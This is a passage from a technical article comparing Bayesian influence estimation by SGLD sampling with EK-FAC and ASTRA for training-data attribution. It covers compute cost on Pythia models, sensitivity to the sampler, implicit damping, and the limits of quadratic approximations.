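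Kreer and colleagues also compared the computing time of Bayesian influence and EK-FAC on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. For the largest models, Bayesian influence was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC spent most of its time estimating curvature from a million text samples, and its stored results took up 41 GiB for the largest model.

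This comparison favours sampling, because EK-FAC can reuse its curvature estimate for any number of training sequences, whereas Bayesian influence needs a forward pass for every sequence at every draw. With the 2,000 draws used here, scoring a million sequences would take two billion forward passes, while EK-FAC would need about one gradient per sequence. Kreer and colleagues therefore recommend their method for small sets of queries and for detailed comparisons between tokens. One set of draws gives the influence of every training token on every query token. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest correlations linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings. The researchers did not retrain these larger models, so the speed comparison does not measure accuracy.

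### Dependence on the sampler

In principle, more draws bring the estimate closer to the exact covariance, whereas more data cannot remove the error from EK-FAC's Kronecker structure. But SGLD may not sample a network's flat regions correctly, and its usual convergence guarantees may not apply. The LDS was stable across a wide range of settings on ResNet-9, as long as the sampled losses had settled, but it was sensitive to the settings on Pythia-14M, where Kreer and colleagues attribute the poor result to difficulties with sampling.

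Two of these settings, β and τ, are part of the definition of the influence being measured, so better sampling can't determine them. In the quadratic approximation, they act as damping of τ/(Nβ) on the average Hessian, so a method that avoids the Hessian still requires a choice of damping. For ResNet-9 this damping was 10,000/200 = 50, compared with 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC in the same experiment.

It doesn't avoid the rescaling problem either, because the pull towards θ* depends on ordinary distance in parameter space, which changes when we rescale the units. The practical estimate of the LLC has the same problem, although the LLC itself is invariant.

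### The case for damped quadratic estimates

With a damped GGN, the influence formula describes a small response around the trained network, as the PBRF does, so the network doesn't need to have only one good parameter setting. Exact redundancies among the parameters also matter less than you would expect from the number of flat directions, because the gradients have no component along the directions these redundancies create.

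The objection is that gradients and curvature at one point can't reveal how the loss behaves further away, and at a crossing they may reveal nothing. Sampling can explore the loss further away, but the retraining results don't yet show that doing so improves influence estimates in ordinary networks. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage on small sets of images might come from errors in EK-FAC rather than the shape of the loss.

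EK-FAC also represented quadratic methods poorly on this kind of network, because ASTRA, with scores averaged over several trained models, had a much higher LDS on ResNet-9. Comparing Bayesian influence with ASTRA on the same networks, averaging scores over the same number of models for each, would separate the error of the quadratic approximation from the error of EK-FAC.
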